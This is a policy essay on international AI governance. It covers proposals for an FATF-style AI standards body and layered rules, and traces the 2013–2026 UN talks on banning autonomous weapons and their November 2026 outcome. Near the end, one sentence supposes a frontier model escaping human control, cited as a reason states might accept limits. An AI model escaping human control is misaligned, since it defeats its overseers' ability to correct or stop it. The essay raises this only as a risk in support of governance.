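Robert Trager (2026), an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December for something between technical talks and a treaty. His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, without sending inspectors into banks, and lists the countries that fail. Banks then avoid those countries because they fear large fines and losing access to dollars. The group has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

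An AI standards body could work the same way. It might require members to make companies accept outside safety tests, and to allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision. To check compliance, it could read each country's laws and get data from the companies that supply computing power. Members would refuse to trade AI technology with countries that didn't comply. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold its chipmaking machines, and South Korea its memory chips. Trager thinks that governments could set this up within months and that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

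The proposal's great advantage is speed, and it lets middle powers use leverage that the landmine campaigners lacked. But the Financial Action Task Force depends heavily on American power, because banks everywhere need dollars. An AI body might have to start by listing the United States, whose main national safety measure is a voluntary accord. The Dutch and South Korean governments would then have to cut off an ally that protects them and buys much of what they make. Reading a country's laws also reveals little about how well it enforces them, and the Task Force has found that many countries with good laws use them poorly.

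The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, by a technology policy adviser, proposes several layers of rules instead of one treaty. National laws would bind the labs, agreed capability levels would trigger tests before release, and countries would have to report incidents across borders. Only the most capable systems would face inspections like the IAEA's, which would rely on monitoring computing power. The columnist draws on the UN's talks about hacking, which began in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The next round deadlocked, and the norms are still not binding.

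A layered system could begin with incident reports, which the United States and China have already accepted in principle, and add inspections later. It would also keep working if one layer failed. But governments might adopt only the easy layers, as they did with hacking. Countries that want inspections could guard against this by having the first agreement set a date for negotiating them, while the other side still wants their signature.

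## Negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, are the only kind of AI that states have seriously tried to bring under a weapons ban. Diplomats have discussed them for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by another two years.

### From a human rights report to an expert group

The talks grew out of a call for a pause. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states to halt work on "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on international rules. He warned that leaving machines to decide whom to kill "also risks taking humanity out of the loop", a line Maigné quotes in *AI's 'Oppenheimer Moment'*. No major military power declared a moratorium.

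Heyns had reported to the Human Rights Council, but diplomats took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Its members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The choice of forum kept police use of autonomous weapons out of the talks, because the Convention deals with armed conflict. It also gave each member (128 today) a veto, because the Convention's members decide by consensus.

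By 2018 a clear majority of the states taking part wanted to negotiate a treaty. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed one, while France and Germany suggested a political declaration with no legal force, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018). In 2019 all the members accepted 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Like most AI ethics guidelines, the principles were easy to accept because they don't specify what anyone should do differently.

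Treaty supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution but resolutions on such matters bind nobody.

| Vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, committee | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2024, full Assembly | Two days of consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025, full Assembly | Finish the experts' draft, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 |
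| October 2026, committee | Negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support hardly changed as the requests grew, but the United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the next two. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes this shift partly to the change of president. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026. It has said it would support a ban on using these weapons, but not on developing them.

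### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-part approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war and set conditions for using all the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the experts' draft as it stood in August. The draft prohibited weapons whose effects a user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it required human judgement and control, tests in realistic conditions, and reliable selection of targets.

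The draft contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC wanted one because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without risking the deaths of civilians, or of soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also wanted to restore a rule, which the drafters had removed, that would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other objects can stop being military targets within hours, as when a bus that carried troops in the morning returns to ordinary use by the afternoon.

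The text got weaker at the experts' last session, which ended on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable and its decisions explainable. It still restricts systems that can't comply with the laws of war, but those laws already forbid their use.

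Opponents of a treaty see that overlap as a reason not to write one. They argue that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. This is a fair objection to a treaty that only repeats the law, but an officer still needs to know how long a drone may search for targets before somebody has to check on it.

### Which weapons count

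The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. States have argued over most of those words. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count only if it does all three, because they feared a looser test would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

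China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to delete it because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and because a government might claim that a system for destroying vehicles was exempt.

According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on what it was designed to do. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is based on design purpose. A capability test stops a government from escaping the rules by saying that it never meant a weapon to work alone, but it also means that a software update could turn an ordinary drone into a regulated weapon.

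The chair also explained how the draft treats groups of targets. If officers send a weapon to attack a particular tank column, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they send it to look for any tanks in an area, the weapon selects the targets, so the definition covers it.

### What "human control" requires

Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy any enemy artillery it finds. Some states say the laws of war require "meaningful human control". Bruun and colleagues explain that, on this view, a person would have to keep making decisions throughout the attack, so the officer would need to watch the drone and be ready to stop each strike. Other states think how much human involvement the law requires depends on the setting, so the original order might be enough in an empty desert but not on the edge of a town.

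The chair's compromise was "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase most states had endorsed by the end of 2025. States still disagreed about its legal effect. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC believed that existing law implicitly required such control. The United States regarded it as a useful way to obey the law but not as a duty in itself. India and Israel worried that the phrase did not make clear whether it covered a weapon's design as well as its use.

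Türkiye joined the consensus in September only after stating for the record that, in its view, the references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control. On that reading, the officer who drew a box on a map may well have exercised enough control. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

A treaty could therefore include the phrase and leave every army free to carry on as before. Fixed limits on the time, area and number of strikes allowed under one order would be easier to follow but harder to agree on, because governments would know exactly what they were giving up.

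### Five days in November

When the review conference opened on 16 November, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's members, but they disagreed about the timetable. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, and about a dozen states supported that deadline. A larger group wanted a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

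Russia blocked the conference before the debate could begin by refusing to accept the agenda unless observers, who included the European Union and campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state backed this demand. Delegates spent much of the week in closed, informal meetings and never reviewed how members were applying the Convention, which is the purpose of a review conference. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes Russia using much the same tactic two years earlier.

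*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but news agencies confirm the main events. A clear majority had backed the 2028 proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening all its important parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Friday's draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law, though nobody seemed sure what the term meant.

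Overnight the majority made a series of concessions on the wording. It first replaced the proposed "protocol" with an instrument that would have binding and non-binding parts, with a presumption that this would end up as a protocol. It then dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

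The conference finally decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group can recommend whether this should become a binding protocol, according to A News, but the members would also have to agree to that. A state that opposes a binding protocol can therefore block the text, or accept it and then prevent it from becoming binding.

The new mandate is slightly stronger than the earlier ones. In 2021 members told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The new mandate moves on to the instrument itself, though members still haven't settled its nature.

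### Where France, Germany and Britain stood

News reports disagree about the large European countries' positions on binding rules. The Russian news site The Insider, citing the Guardian, lists France, Germany and Britain among the states that wanted only a politically binding document. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* says France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures.

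Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) helps to explain the confusion. In it, about 40 states, including France and Germany, declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The statement did not specify whether the result should be legally binding, so both governments could sign it and still prefer something short of a treaty, as they had in 2018. Britain didn't sign, although it has often called the Convention its preferred forum, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The Guardian's version fits Britain's record best. France and Germany clearly wanted negotiations, but they might not have insisted on a treaty.

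### Failure or progress?

Campaigners called the result a failure. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

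Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to develop a pact a "significant achievement" but admitted that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She said the way to a binding instrument "is still open". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which weapons states can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

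Nakamitsu is right that the talks could have ended with nothing, and the experts now have a definition and a draft to work from. But the campaigners have the better argument about what states conceded, because Russia and the United States accepted no new duties and kept their vetoes. The mandate will look like progress if the 2028 text contains a prohibition that constrains at least one army.

### What stood in the way

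The consensus rule is the obvious reason negotiations did not start. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing them, though Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and hinted that others were hiding behind Russia (Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*). A simple majority vote would have launched negotiations, because 70 of the 128 members openly supported them. A two-thirds vote, the usual margin for adopting a treaty at an international conference, would have required 86 votes if every member voted. Given the vote in New York, supporters might have found the other 16, but that vote did not bind any country.

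Consensus can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same forum adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same rule. Armies did not much want blinding lasers, but they do want autonomy, above all because of electronic jamming in Ukraine. A drone that depends on a radio link becomes useless when the enemy jams the signal. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes drones that could keep following a target chosen by a human and strike it after losing contact.

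Sources disagree about how far armies have gone beyond this. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, while Stop Killer Robots says that armies have already tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a drone that finishes an attack by itself may not have selected its target. Either way, a government that is at war or expects to be will be reluctant to give up a weapon that still works under jamming.

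Some difficulties come from the technology itself. A drone may look the same whether or not its software lets it choose targets, so an inspector would learn little by looking at it. The ICRC also stresses that these weapons, unlike a bullet, can behave unpredictably. Some of the trouble over definitions comes from weapons older than modern AI. Navies have had guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, and governments don't want to ban those by accident.

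The military value of autonomous weapons seems to have been the main obstacle to a ban, and the consensus rule let a few states that valued them block one. Technical problems mattered less than people often suppose. By September the experts, including those from Russia and the United States, had agreed by consensus on a working definition, but those two governments then resisted moving from defining the weapons to regulating them.

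### A treaty made somewhere else

States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the Convention, either through the General Assembly or on their own, as the countries behind the landmine and cluster munition treaties did. Until 2026 most preferred to wait for the Geneva talks to finish. Løvold thinks that states serious about the problem must now go elsewhere, which Human Rights Watch had already recommended in *Killer Robots* (2021), after that year's conference.

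A separate treaty could be much stricter. It could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people and cover police as well as armies. Austria warned the expert group that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

A treaty negotiated through the General Assembly would lack the armies that matter most. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and China probably would too. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Some of the willing states might also hesitate. Finland joined Brazil's statement in 2025 but left the landmine treaty four months later because of Russia. Poland has also left the landmine treaty, and it abstained in the 2025 General Assembly vote.

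Supporters could pursue both routes. They could start drafting a strict treaty now, while taking part in the Geneva talks, and announce that they will open it for signature if the talks produce nothing binding by 2028. This would give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise, though perhaps not a very strong one, since they could ignore the strict treaty.

In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also launched a forum on military AI, which brings together governments, companies and researchers. According to WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026), the forum will write voluntary guidelines for companies, compile a shared vocabulary for terms such as "autonomy", and study misuse by armed groups. The Associated Press reported in Boston 25 News that the UNIDIR centre running the forum has funding from the United States,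 Russia, China, Britain and France.

A common vocabulary might help the Geneva experts, who have spent years trying to define "control". But governments that fund a dictionary can still oppose a treaty. The United States also stayed away from the UN's first general discussion of military AI in June, according to Klare (2026).

### The distance from general-purpose AI

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most AI. The definition covers systems that include a weapon, so it excludes a language model in a data centre and software that recommends targets to an officer who then decides. The September text doesn't mention development. A country could comply fully and still train a model that breaks into other people's computers. The UN would need other talks to deal with that, because it handles military and civilian AI separately. Its scientific panel on AI and its Global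 Dialogue on AI Governance, both set up in 2025, cover only non-military uses.

Failure of the Geneva talks would not rule out limits on general-purpose AI. An autonomous weapon mainly threatens the enemy, so the army that owns it has little reason to give it up, but a model that escapes human control also threatens the country that built it, which gives that country a reason to accept limits. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre more easily than they can read the software in thousands of drones. A treaty on frontier models would also need far fewer members, and Russia, which did most to block the November mandate, is not a leader in training such models.

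The United States, a leading developer of frontier AI, also opposed binding rules in Geneva. An agreement on frontier AI could avoid the consensus rule and the argument over the word "lethal", but it would still need the United States to sign.
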